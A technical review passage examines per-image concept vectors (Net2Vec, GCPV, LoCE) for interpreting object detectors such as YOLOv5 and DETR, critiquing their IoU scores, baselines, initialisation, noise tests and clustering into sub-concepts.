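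The choice of layer also affects the score, but the choice of photographs can affect it more. Across eight YOLOv5 layers, per-image vectors average between 0.54 and 0.69 on MS COCO. On the capybara photographs they average between 0.76 and 0.87, even though the network's training data had no labelled capybaras. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute the higher scores to simple scenes and close-up animals. Scores also vary a lot within a dataset. For the layer that averages 0.69 on MS COCO, the standard deviation is 0.23.

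A final choice is whether to test on new images. Fong and Vedaldi fit each vector on one set of images and score it on another. Mikriukov and colleagues score a per-image vector on the image and label they fitted it to, since they don't expect it to work well on other images. The vector's IoU therefore measures how well a weighted sum can fit the label, not how well the vector would do on new images.

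### Does the vector itself depend on size?

Schwalbe tried to find out whether networks represent near and distant instances of a concept differently, or whether small objects merely score lower because of how IoU is calculated. The study used two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, and Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object. The concepts were people's legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes.

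MS COCO has no masks for these body parts, but it gives the positions of many people's joints and eyes. Schwalbe made concept labels by drawing a line along each arm and leg and a dot at each ankle, wrist and eye. Schwalbe also estimated each person's height in the image from the distances between the points, assuming standard proportions and a real height of 1.7 metres. This worked for about 46% of the annotated people.

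The experiments used three size groups, based on a person's height relative to the image: "far" (0.2 to 0.38), "middle" (0.38 to 0.71) and "close" (0.71 to 1.33). The "close" group includes people who are partly outside the frame. Each body part had more than 10,000 training annotations and 300 test annotations in every group.

Vectors fitted to all sizes together did worse on some size groups than on others, but by no more than Schwalbe expected from the effect of size on IoU. This is weak evidence on its own, because the paper gives no figure for the expected drop. A second comparison avoids this problem by testing two vectors on the same images, one fitted to all sizes and one fitted only to the size being tested. Training on a single size sometimes made the results on that size worse, whereas it should have improved them if, for example, distant legs needed their own vector. Schwalbe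 also tried larger filters, which base the prediction at each position on neighbouring positions as well. These improved the results somewhat but rarely changed which layer was best.

In the best layers, the vector for each size had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector for all sizes, and the "far" vector differed most. Weighted combinations of the size-specific vectors reached a cosine similarity of at most 0.95 with the all-sizes vector. Schwalbe concludes that the networks' representations of body parts are mostly independent of size, and that training on only one size loses some information.

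The second comparison supports this conclusion better than the cosines do. Fong and Vedaldi's vectors for "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.81, so a value just above 0.7 would still allow a large difference between far and near. The networks and labels differ, but a cosine of 0.7 is still an angle of about 45 degrees.

The design also made it fairly easy for a single vector to do well. Schwalbe fitted the vectors with a loss based on the Dice score of each image, which gives small objects more influence than Net2Vec's loss does. Far people also outnumbered close ones by enough that the two groups probably had a similar total number of labelled pixels. Even the people labelled far were fairly large in the image. The shortest people in the study were a fifth as tall as the image, whereas a car 25 pixels wide in a 640-pixel image takes up 4% of the width. So the result doesn't rule out the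 separate groups of near and distant cars that Mikriukov and colleagues later found in YOLOv5.

### Boxes and ellipses instead of exact masks

Exact masks are expensive, and many datasets have only bounding boxes. In 2023 Mikriukov and colleagues tested whether rough labels would work well enough. They replaced each mask with either the filled box or an ellipse inside it, fitted per-image vectors to these shapes, and grouped similar vectors. They then measured purity, the extent to which a group contains vectors for only one concept.

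With vectors that combined three YOLOv5 layers, the average purity over 50 runs fell from 0.90 with exact masks to 0.85 with either boxes or ellipses. The number of groups rose from 10.2 to 10.8 with boxes and 12.6 with ellipses. Under a stricter rule for accepting groups, purity fell from 0.91 to 0.88, and the number of groups rose from 16.9 to 21.2 with boxes and 22.8 with ellipses. Mikriukov and colleagues infer that cutting off parts of an object, as an ellipse does, harms the vector more than adding some background, as a box does.

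This is encouraging for grouping vectors, but it doesn't justify using boxes to measure reconstruction. If an object is an ellipse, its filled box has an IoU of only $\pi/4$, or 0.79, with the true mask. A flawless reconstruction would therefore score 0.79 against the box label, and one that spilled into the corners would score higher. For a thin diagonal object, such as a giraffe's neck, a flawless reconstruction would score far lower.

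### Trivial baselines

A mask that covers the whole image has an IoU equal to the object's share of the image, and marking pixels at random does no better on average. For the object sizes that Mikriukov and colleagues kept in 2023, this baseline ranges from 0.025 to 0.8. An IoU of 0.6 is therefore excellent for a small object, but for a very large one it is worse than the score from covering the whole image.

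Schwalbe encountered this problem with Net2Vec, whose published scores for object parts average below 0.05. Schwalbe confirmed those scores but found that an all-white mask scores equally well. Changing the loss, optimiser, batch size and learning rate produced masks that followed the body parts. Leaving out Net2Vec's step of turning channel values into zeros and ones made no noticeable difference.

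One test in the 2025 study of per-image vectors gives a hint of the trivial score. When Mikriukov and colleagues started the fits with every weight at 1, the average IoU in three late YOLOv5 layers stayed between 0.16 and 0.22, yet almost no fit scored exactly 0. Masks that nearly always overlap the object but match it so poorly probably cover most of the image. If so, marking the whole image would score near 0.2 on these photographs, about as much as the best single channels in the same study. A fixed blob in the middle of the frame might score higher, since photographers tend to centre their subjects.

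Single-channel scores in the older work need to be judged by a different standard. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector for a concept if its pooled IoU exceeds 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is surprisingly low, that Bau and colleagues give no reason for it, and that even the best channels they show reach only 0.3. Scores are low partly because the strict activation cutoff leaves few pixels marked. If a concept fills 2% of all pixels and a channel marks 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.25 even if every marked pixel belongs to the concept.

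Bau and colleagues also had some evidence that the low bar isn't meaningless. When they replaced the channels of AlexNet's fifth layer with random mixtures of them, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Human raters accepted 71% of the labels the method gave to interpretable channels in that layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. But in the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels, compared with 82% of those written by people.

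Per-image vectors need a stricter control than an all-white mask. The coarsest map of the small YOLOv5 has more channels (512) than activation pixels (400). If the activations at those 400 pixels are linearly independent, every pattern on the grid, even a random one, has a vector that reproduces it exactly. Mikriukov and colleagues' argument that a weighted sum is too simple to overfit is plausible for the finest map, with 6,400 positions and 128 channels, but not for the coarsest, where the fit may miss a perfect score only because it stops after 50 steps. A simple check would be to fit a second vector to the same activations, using the label from another photograph. Only the amount by which the true label scores higher could count as evidence that the layer separates the car from its surroundings.

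## Fitting a separate vector to each image

A per-image vector uses the same weighted sum as Net2Vec but is fitted to only one photograph and its concept label. Mikriukov and colleagues wanted to know how a network's representation of a concept varies across a dataset, which a vector fitted to many images at once can't show.

Smaller random training sets would hardly have helped. Suppose 10 of 100 car photographs show distant cars, and someone draws 10 photographs at random to get a vector for distant cars. Mikriukov and colleagues calculate that the chance of drawing all ten is about 6 in 100 trillion, and the chance of drawing at least seven is below one in a million. Training on one image at a time gives every photograph of a distant car its own vector.

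A vector fitted to a photograph with both near and distant cars still mixes them, because the label marks every car. Fitting one vector per car would avoid this, but it is unclear how to treat the other cars in the scene. If they count as background, the vector has to separate one car from the rest. Leaving them out of the loss doesn't quite work either, because they also affect the activations at neighbouring positions. Using only photographs with a single car would exclude crowded streets. Mikriukov and colleagues leave this to later work.

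### The procedure

For one image, one concept and one layer, the 2025 version (LoCE) goes like this:

1. Run the network on the image and record the layer's activation map.
2. Rescale every channel of the map, and the concept label, to 100 by 100.
3. Set all C weights of the vector to 0.
4. At each of the 10,000 positions, compute the weighted sum and apply the sigmoid.
5. Compare the result with the label using Net2Vec's loss, and change the weights with AdamW, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.1.
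6. Do steps 4 and 5 fifty times and keep the final vector.

A street scene with cars and people gives two vectors per layer, one for each concept. On MS COCO, this gave 3,212 vectors per layer from 2,382 photographs and 19 concepts. The fitting takes about as much computation as Net2Vec's, since both methods go through every image a few dozen times.

With all the weights at 0, every sigmoid value is one half and the mask is useless, but the loss still has a slope. If $\alpha$ comes from the share of this particular image that the car fills, the slope is

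$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_k} \;\propto\; \bar a_k^{\,\text{car}} - \bar a_k^{\,\text{background}},$$

the average of channel $k$ on the car minus its average on the background. This is also the direction of the PatCAV vector in its simplest form. AdamW largely ignores the size of a slope, and its first step moves every weight by the full learning rate. After one step, each weight is therefore 0.1 or −0.1, depending on whether its channel is higher on the car or on the background.

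In the first toy photograph, channel 1 averages 2 on the car and 0.4 on the background, while channel 2 averages 1.75 and 1.6. Both weights first go to 0.1, and the mask covers all nine positions. As the weight of channel 1 grows, the sigmoid values on the car approach 1, where the slope is nearly flat, so the background positions dominate the slope for channel 2. The weight of channel 2 then falls and becomes negative. A simple difference of averages would have left it positive, so the later steps change its sign.

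### The 2023 version

In 2023, Mikriukov and colleagues called their vectors guided concept projection vectors (GCPVs) and fitted them a little differently.

| | GCPV, 2023 | LoCE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | mean absolute error | Net2Vec's loss |
| Penalties in the loss | L1 and L2 | none |
| Starting weights | 1 | 0 |
| Steps | 200 | 50 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes unimportant ones towards 0. The L2 penalty adds up their squares and mainly shrinks large ones. LoCE uses neither penalty, though AdamW's default settings shrink every weight by 0.1% per step, or about 5% over the whole fit.

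The two losses are similar. For a mask value $M$ between 0 and 1, the absolute error is $1 - M$ on the car and $M$ on the background. Adding these up gives Net2Vec's loss with $\alpha = 1/2$, apart from constants. If the 2023 masks went through the sigmoid first, the main changes to the loss in 2025 were dropping the penalties and giving rare concepts more weight.

This makes a large difference for small objects. Suppose a car fills 5% of a photograph, and a mask covers the whole car plus an equal area of road. The mask's mean absolute error is 0.05, the same as an empty mask's. Under Net2Vec's loss with $\alpha = 0.95$, the empty mask has half the agreement of a perfect mask, while the oversized mask has 97%. This may be one reason the 2023 experiments left out objects smaller than 2.5% of the image and the 2025 experiments could include them.

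### An earlier version with gradients

The idea of fitting one vector per image predates both versions. Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017) used it without masks or a detector in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*. They trained the classifier AlexNet to recognise attributes of faces, such as "smiling" or "black hair", and of scenes.

Zhang and colleagues derive their vectors from the network's output. AlexNet consists mostly of weighted sums and ReLUs, which replace negative values with 0. For a single image, the set of active ReLUs is fixed, so they can treat the score for "smiling" as a weighted sum of a layer's activations plus a constant. The gradient of the score gives the weights. Another face activates different ReLUs, so its weights are different. To filter out noise, they keep only a small selection of positions and channels, the same for all images.

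A gradient shows which activations raise the network's score for "smiling", whereas a fitted concept vector shows which activations distinguish the labelled pixels from the rest of the image, whether or not the network's output depends on them. The gradient also has a separate weight for every position, as TCAV's vectors do.

Zhang and colleagues used these vectors to look for flaws the network had learned from biased training data. For each face, they computed the cosine between the vectors for two attributes. "Smiling" and "black hair" are unrelated, so their cosine should be near 0. If it isn't, the network may be using the same irrelevant features for both. "Wearing lipstick" and "double chin" had error rates of 8.1% and 4.5%, below the average of 11.1%, yet they were among the four attributes whose relationships to other attributes deviated most from what was expected. The researchers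 also used the method to predict which combinations of attributes the network would handle badly. Accuracy was 40% on the top five, compared with 60% on combinations chosen only for being rare in the training data and 74% on ordinary images.

Zhang and colleagues averaged the cosines and left the local concept vectors separate. Mikriukov and colleagues cite this as the only earlier work with such vectors, but write, not quite correctly, that it averaged them into a global one. Zhang and colleagues also remark that one could cluster the gradients of different images into "local modes", which is close to what Mikriukov and colleagues later did with fitted vectors.

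### Why a shared vector can fail where separate ones succeed

Suppose a near car has the activation pixel $(2, 0)$ and the road around it $(0, 1)$, while a distant car in another photograph has $(0, 2)$ and its road $(1, 0)$. The vector $(1, -1)$ perfectly separates the car from the road in the first photograph, and $(-1, 1)$ does so in the second. No shared vector $(v_1, v_2)$ works for both, because $v_1$ must be positive to include the near car, and a positive $v_1$ also marks the second road.

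The layer nevertheless represents "car" simply. With weights $(1, 1)$, both cars get a sum of 2 and both roads get 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them. This boundary is flat but doesn't pass through the origin, so Net2Vec and LoCE, which have no offset, can't find it. Schwalbe's variant could, because it fits an offset along with the weights. In a real layer with hundreds of channels, some channel may be nearly constant and act as an offset, so this problem is probably rarer than the two-channel example suggests.

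An offset doesn't always help. Suppose the two cars are still at $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, but both photographs have background at $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$. The vector $(1, -2)$ gives the near car 2 and the backgrounds 0 and −2. A sum of 0 counts as background, so this vector separates the near car perfectly, and $(-2, 1)$ does the same for the distant car. With a shared vector $(v_1, v_2)$, the two cars' sums add up to $2v_1 + 2v_2$, and so do the two backgrounds' sums. If both cars are above the threshold, at least one background must be above it too.

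A curved boundary solves this case. The rule "car if the two channels differ by more than 1" classifies every position correctly, as does a rule that accepts any position marked by either of the two vectors. The layer's output does distinguish cars from background, but a single weighted sum can't separate them.

No boundary can resolve the conflict that arises when $(2, 1)$ is part of a car in one photograph and part of a shopfront in another, as in the toy photographs of the first section. Any rule that uses one activation pixel at a time must give the same answer both times. Separate vectors can still reconstruct both photographs, but only because the labels determine which vector goes with which photograph. On a new photograph, the choice of vector would have to depend on something else in the scene.

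In all three cases, the per-image vectors score well and the shared vector scores badly, so we can't tell the cause from the gap alone. Refitting the global vector with an offset would at least show how much of the gap comes from not having one. Mikriukov and colleagues don't include this refit in their comparison.

### Where the fit starts

Net2Vec's loss is not convex, so the result can depend on the starting weights. Mikriukov and colleagues tried four sets of starting weights (all ones, random values between 0 and 1, random values from a normal distribution, and all zeros) on 950 MS COCO images, 50 for each of the 19 concepts. They count a fit as failed if its IoU is exactly 0. The table gives the average IoU for some of the detector layers, with the failure rate in brackets.

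| Layer | Ones | Uniform | Normal | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, block 9 | 0.21 (73.2%) | 0.39 (46.5%) | 0.52 (23.3%) | 0.55 (22.2%) |
| YOLOv5, block 12 | 0.73 (0.5%) | 0.74 (0.7%) | 0.62 (15.3%) | 0.69 (5.3%) |
| YOLOv5, block 17 | 0.16 (0.0%) | 0.22 (0.1%) | 0.52 (16.5%) | 0.62 (4.5%) |
| DETR, encoder layer 4 | 0.02 (96.6%) | 0.41 (37.9%) | 0.62 (9.3%) | 0.68 (1.2%) |
| DETR, encoder layer 6 | 0.65 (0.7%) | 0.65 (1.2%) | 0.61 (6.0%) | 0.66 (0.2%) |

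The differences in IoU between starting points are not minimal, although Mikriukov and colleagues describe them that way and therefore compare the starting points by failure rate. Failure rate can be misleading. In block 17, starting from a vector of ones never fails by their definition, yet the average IoU is 0.16, probably because the masks cover most of the image.

They say that starting the weights at 1 gives poor results because many of the best weights are negative, so these weights start with the wrong sign. AdamW makes this worse because it moves a weight by at most roughly 0.1 per step, so a weight needs about ten steps just to get from 1 to 0.

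Saturation is probably a second cause. If all the weights start at 1, the sum at each position adds up hundreds of channel values and can easily be far from 0. The mask then starts out empty if the sums are strongly negative everywhere, or full if they are strongly positive. In both cases the sigmoid is almost flat, so the gradient is too small to guide the fit well. That would explain how the same starting point can give almost all zeros in one layer and almost none in another.

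Zeros are a good default, but not the best choice everywhere. In block 12 of YOLOv5, ones give a higher IoU than zeros and fail a tenth as often. In the first tested layer of Swin, zeros fail almost every time, while ones fail on 54.3% of images.

The 2023 vectors were initialized to ones. In a later test, the layers where this initialization did worst included two of the YOLOv5 layers used in 2023, in blocks 17 and 20. That test used a different loss and a quarter as many steps, so the 2023 vectors may have been fine, but refitting them would be worthwhile.

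### Resolution and failed fits

The fit also fails less often when it compares the mask and label at a larger size. In block 9 of YOLOv5, the failure rate was 51.8% at 50 by 50, 22.2% at 100 by 100, 11.7% at 150 by 150, and 6.5% at 200 by 200. In DETR, no fit failed at 200 by 200 in any tested layer. Mikriukov and colleagues chose 100 by 100 as a compromise, since 200 by 200 takes four times as much computation.

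Paulke, Hansen and colleagues applied LoCE to street scenes in *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*, shrinking the labels to the grid of the network's deepest encoder layer. This takes little compute and avoids interpolating values between grid positions, but distant cars can disappear from the label.

Mikriukov and colleagues attribute most failures to small objects. The label may have no pixels left after rescaling, or the object may be much smaller than those in the training data. They also mention wrong labels and objects that look very different from others in their category. They say the remaining failures occur either because no flat boundary exists or because the fit gets stuck in a local minimum. They advise choosing a resolution that suits the data, correcting the labels and selecting test images carefully.

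Vanished labels can explain only a few of these failures. When a label has no pixels, the fit must fail in every layer of every network, but at 50 by 50 it fails on only 0.3% of images in one layer of the classifier MobileNetV3. If all networks used the same 950 images, at most about three labels vanished, while the fit failed on nearly 500 images in block 9 of YOLOv5.

The finer comparison at 200 by 200 also seems to improve the fit itself, rather than just turning zeros into tiny overlaps. If the images that already worked at 50 by 50 keep their average score, the newly successful ones must average about 0.55 to produce the reported total. It is unclear why the finer comparison helps so much in this layer.

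The lack of a flat boundary can't by itself force an IoU of exactly 0 either. If the weights are the channel values at a car pixel where at least one channel is nonzero, the weighted sum at that pixel is a sum of squares. It is therefore positive, and the mask includes at least that pixel. So when the car has such a pixel, a vector with some overlap exists, and a score of 0 means that the fit ended at a vector with none.

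A fit that counts as a failure may still have reached the minimum of its loss. For example, suppose a layer has one channel, with value 1 on the car and 3 on the background. Net2Vec's loss, balanced between car and background, is lowest at a weight of about −0.8. The sigmoid is then about 0.3 on the car and 0.08 on the background. A cut at 0.2 would give a perfect mask, but the cut at one half gives an empty one, so the fit counts as a failure. The cause is again the missing offset. By the maximum IoU from the 2023 experiments, this fit would have been a success, so reporting that measure alongside the failure rate would show how many failures are of this kind.

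### Transformer tokens as activation maps

A transformer layer outputs a list of tokens, each with C numbers. The reshaping that turns DETR's encoder tokens into an activation map also works for the classifier ViT, which divides a 224 by 224 image into a 14 by 14 grid and has one token for each of the 196 patches. Mikriukov and colleagues leave out ViT's 197th token, which collects information for the classification, because it doesn't correspond to a patch.

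Self-attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image, so a token doesn't have to keep representing its own patch. If tokens came to represent other parts of the image from layer to layer, the reconstructions should get steadily worse. In DETR's encoder, their average IoU falls only slightly, from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.64 in the sixth. One likely reason is that each layer adds its result to the token's previous values instead of replacing them.

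The entries of DETR's decoder have no such grid, so Mikriukov and colleagues leave the decoder out. They suggest plotting its cross-attention weights instead, which show how strongly each query draws on each position of the encoder's output. Such a plot can show that a query draws on the area around a car, but it doesn't give a vector for "car" to compare with vectors from other layers or images.

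### Accuracy by layer and dataset

Mikriukov and colleagues applied the final settings to MS COCO, the capybara photographs and PASCAL VOC, an older collection with mostly simpler scenes. The table gives the average IoU. The strides and channel numbers follow from the standard designs of the small YOLOv5 and of DETR's ResNet-50 backbone.

| Layer | Stride | Channels | MS COCO | PASCAL VOC | Capybaras |
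|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, block 6 | 16 | 256 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| YOLOv5, block 8 | 32 | 512 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| YOLOv5, block 9 (end of backbone) | 32 | 512 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| YOLOv5, block 12 | 16 | 512 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| YOLOv5, block 16 | 8 | 256 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| YOLOv5, block 17 | 8 | 128 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| YOLOv5, block 20 | 16 | 256 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
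| YOLOv5, block 23 | 32 | 512 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| DETR, backbone stage 3 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| DETR, condensing layer | 32 | 256 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| DETR, encoder layer 1 | 32 | 256 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| DETR, encoder layer 2 | 32 | 256 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| DETR, encoder layer 3 | 32 | 256 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| DETR, encoder layer 4 | 32 | 256 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
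| DETR, encoder layer 5 | 32 | 256 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| DETR, encoder layer 6 | 32 | 256 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The layers rank in nearly the same order on all three datasets, so the differences between them are probably not due to the particular photographs used. The average also varies with the kind of object. In block 6 of YOLOv5, the average on MS COCO is 0.74 for animals, 0.71 for people and 0.64 for vehicles, and the order is the same in DETR's backbone.

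Block 9 of YOLOv5 stands out for its low scores. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that it learned less useful features because it has the coarsest grid, other blocks bypass it, and it mainly serves the part of the head that finds very large objects. But much of the gap comes from failed fits. At 200 by 200, where fewer fits fail, block 9 scores only 0.06 below block 8.

Mikriukov and colleagues also blame coarse grids for low scores in general. But the grid explains little within YOLOv5, where block 17 has one of the two finest grids and scores lower than block 8, which has one of the coarsest. Blocks 12 and 16, which score well, stack the channels of two earlier maps, and Mikriukov and colleagues think the mixture of resolutions makes them richer. Their good scores may also come from having more channels than the blocks that follow them, since a vector with more weights can fit any label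 more closely. From block 16 to block 17, the number of channels halves and the IoU falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

A similar doubt applies to DETR's condensing layer. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute its drop in score to the reduction from 2,048 channels to 256, which they say partly erases what the backbone had learned. But they compare it with the backbone's third stage, and the condensing layer takes its input from the fourth, so the drop could also come from the extra stage or its coarser grid. The encoder gets all its information about the image from the condensing layer, yet the encoder's first layer scores higher again, so some of the information that seemed lost must still have been there, in a form that a weighted sum at a single position couldn't pick out.

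Very early layers do badly in convolutional networks. In block 4 of YOLOv5, the masks are grainy, presumably because each position depends on too small a window to distinguish a car from other things with similar edges and colours. In the classifiers, the last layers also do worse. ViT falls from 0.66 to 0.52 on MS COCO, although its grid stays the same size, so lower resolution can't be the reason. Mikriukov and colleagues' other explanation, that a classifier has to name the object but not locate it, fits better. DETR has to do both, and its last encoder layer loses much less.

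### Noise

Mikriukov and colleagues also tested whether small disturbances to an image change its vector. They added noise to 950 MS COCO photographs, kept the labels unchanged, fitted new vectors, and compared each with the vector from the clean photograph. They measured similarity by the correlation between the two vectors' weights, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean weight. The correlation is 1 if the weights follow the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated.

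Gaussian noise changes every pixel by a random amount, here with a standard deviation of 1% to 10% of the brightness range. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels, here 0.1% to 1%, white or black. The table shows the mildest and strongest setting of each.

| Layer | Gaussian, 1% | Gaussian, 10% | Salt and pepper, 0.1% | Salt and pepper, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, block 6 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
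| YOLOv5, block 14 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| YOLOv5, block 20 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| DETR, backbone stage 3 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| DETR, encoder layer 2 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| DETR, encoder layer 6 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Faint Gaussian noise hardly affects the vectors. Stronger noise affects deeper layers more in YOLOv5, but in DETR the last encoder layer is the most robust of the three. Mikriukov and colleagues nevertheless report that deeper layers are affected more, because each further operation amplifies the noise. They call the vectors robust overall, with correlations generally around or above 0.6, but in DETR's second encoder layer, 1% of bad pixels lowers the correlation to 0.40.

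It is hard to say whether a correlation of 0.6 is high, because there is no baseline to compare it with. If the vectors of two unrelated car photographs typically have a correlation of 0.2, then at 0.6 a noisy photograph's vector is still recognisable. If unrelated photographs also reach 0.6, the noise has removed whatever was specific to the image. The test also doesn't show whether the masks get worse. Several quite different vectors can give nearly the same mask, so a low correlation may be harmless for reconstruction. It matters more for grouping images by the similarity of their vectors.

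## Grouping per-image vectors into sub-concepts and reusable vectors

A vector that reconstructs the cars in one photograph may be useless on the next. To get vectors that work on new photographs, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *GCPV*, the first version of their study, sort the per-image vectors into groups of similar ones and average each group. The mean of a group $Q$ is its cluster vector,

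$$v_Q = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{v \in Q} v,$$

and the mean of all the per-image vectors of a concept is its averaged vector. Mikriukov and colleagues kept this approach in the revised version of March 2025.

Suppose two photographs of near cars have the vectors $(2, -1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and two of distant cars have $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$. The cluster vectors are $(2.5, -1)$ and $(-1, 1.5)$. On the two toy photographs from the first section, each gives the same mask as the vectors it averages. The averaged vector of all four is $(0.75, 0.25)$. Averaging has cancelled out the negative weights that excluded the background, so this vector has only positive weights and marks every position in both toy photographs as car. In real networks, cluster vectors reconstruct labels about as well as Net2Vec's vectors do, while averaged vectors mostly do worse.

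### Ward clustering

Ward clustering builds the groups from the bottom up. Every vector starts as a group of its own, and each step merges the two groups whose merger least increases the total squared distance between the vectors and their group means. For two groups $P$ and $Q$, this increase is

$$\Delta(P, Q) = \frac{|P|\,|Q|}{|P| + |Q|}\, \lVert v_P - v_Q \rVert^2.$$

In the toy example, the merging cost is 0.5 each for the two near-car vectors and the two distant-car vectors, but 18.5 for combining the two pairs. This jump suggests that there are two groups.

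The Euclidean distance in the formula depends on both the length and direction of the vectors, but a mask with the cut at one half depends only on direction. The vectors $(2, -1)$ and $(20, -10)$ give identical masks but are 20.1 apart. The distance from $(2, -1)$ to $(-1, 1)$ is only 3.6, so Ward clustering would merge these two first, even though they give nearly opposite masks. Real lengths vary less than this, because 50 steps of about 0.1 keep each weight below about 5.

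Mikriukov and colleagues did not scale the vectors to equal length because this could distort comparisons of how strongly each channel counts. Their noise test, however, measures similarity by correlation, which ignores length. It would be useful to know whether the groups stay the same when the clustering also ignores length.

### Where to stop splitting

The mergers form a tree, with single vectors at the tips and one group of all vectors at the root. To choose groups, Mikriukov and colleagues start at the root and apply a rule with two limits:

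1. If a group contains less than 5% of all the vectors, keep it.
2. If more than 80% of its vectors belong to one concept, keep it.
3. Otherwise, split it into its two branches and apply the rule to each.

A stricter setting uses limits of 2.5% and 90%. The text says a group must pass both checks, but in the algorithm passing either is enough, so a small group passes however mixed it is. Mikriukov and colleagues use this because small mixed groups can point to unusual images or to concepts that the network represents similarly.

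The rule only works when the tree contains vectors for several concepts. If all the vectors are for "car", the root is already 100% pure and the splitting never starts. To find sub-concepts, Mikriukov and colleagues instead choose a merging distance by hand and cut the tree there.

Clustering needs the distance between every pair of vectors, so the computation and memory it takes grow with the square of their number. The 3,212 vectors per layer from MS COCO form about 5.2 million pairs, whose distances take up roughly 40 megabytes. With 100,000 vectors, the distances would take up about 40 gigabytes. Mikriukov and colleagues estimate the computation at $(n \times C)^2$ for $n$ vectors with $C$ weights, which is too high because each distance takes only one pass over the $C$ weights. The total is closer to $n^2 \times C$. According to the 2025 version, clustering is the main reason the method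 takes more computation than Net2Vec, though each trained network needs it only once.

### Flat maps and Gaussian mixtures

An alternative takes less computation and gives clearer pictures. It starts with UMAP, which places high-dimensional points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. Mikriukov and colleagues then fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the points on the map as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre, spread and weight. They try between 1 and 40 clouds and pick the number with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra clouds.

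Clouds are fitted to the vectors for each concept separately, and also to all the vectors together without their labels. If "car" needs several clouds, it may have sub-concepts. If a cloud fitted without labels contains vectors for both cars and trucks, the network may represent the two alike. Many concepts needed several clouds, and many clouds overlapped.

Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge that the flat map distorts the data, and in 2023 they advised against reducing the number of dimensions before clustering. They also write that UMAP preserves local density, which is doubtful. Standard UMAP measures distances around each point relative to its nearest neighbours, which largely evens out differences in density. The size of a concept's cloud of points on the map is therefore poor evidence of how close together its vectors are in the network's feature space.

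The number of clouds can also be misleading. If the vectors for "car" form one curved band, a single ellipse fits it badly and the criterion will select several, even though the band has no gap. Ward clustering avoids the map's distortion, but its tree is harder to read. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods to see which groupings they share.

### Joining vectors from several layers

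Two concepts may look alike in one layer and different in another, so in 2023 Mikriukov and colleagues fitted a vector to the same image in each of several layers and concatenated the vectors. In the small YOLOv5, blocks 10, 17 and 20 have 256, 128 and 256 channels, so the concatenated vector has 640 weights. Each layer's part of the vector gives its own mask, and one can look at the masks separately or average them.

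The table shows the average purity and number of groups over 50 runs, with 100 vectors per category. Purity is the share of all vectors that belong to the most common concept in their group.

| YOLOv5 blocks | Purity (80%, 5%) | Groups | Purity (90%, 2.5%) | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 10.0 | 0.88 | 20.4 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.89 | 10.2 | 0.91 | 17.2 |
| 10, 17 and 20 | 0.90 | 10.2 | 0.91 | 16.9 |

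Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that joined vectors give fewer and purer groups, but the number of groups falls only under the stricter setting, and most of the benefit comes from the second layer. The squared distance between two joined vectors is the sum of the squared distances in each layer. Without rescaling, a layer with longer vectors therefore counts for more, even though nobody chose that weighting.

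SSD, an older convolutional detector, had a purity of 0.84 with three joined layers but needed 16.3 groups under the looser setting. Mikriukov and colleagues infer that SSD represents concepts in more scattered pieces than YOLOv5, and suggest that this may be one reason it detects objects less well. Two detectors are too few to test that explanation. The 2025 version uses only single layers and leaves joined vectors to future work, as well as fitting one vector to the stacked maps of several layers.

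### Near, middle and distant cars

Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the vectors for "car" and applied the cluster vectors to photographs to see which cars each one marked. In YOLOv5 and DETR, they found three groups, for near cars, cars at middle distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and Swin), they found only the first two groups. They suggest this is because the classifiers learned from ImageNet, where most photographs show one large object, and because the classifiers' deeper layers often have grids too coarse for a distant car.

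For "person", the groups also depended on pose, activity, clothing and background, with small groups for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing. Crabbé and van der Schaar's *Concept Activation Regions* also allows a concept's examples to lie in several clusters, but it encloses them in one region, whereas here each group has its own vector.

The groups are useful, but they may not be natural divisions, because Ward clustering finds groups even where there are no gaps. For example, suppose the vectors for eight cars at steadily increasing distances lie on a line at the points 1 to 8. The first mergers form four pairs, each adding 0.5 to the within-group sum of squares. The next mergers form two groups of four, each adding 4, and the last merger adds 32. Cutting the tree anywhere between 4 and 32 gives a near group and a distant group, although the vectors change smoothly with distance. Since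 Mikriukov and colleagues chose the cut by hand, finding three groups is weak evidence about the network. Plotting each vector's position along the main line of variation against the size of the car would show whether there are gaps.

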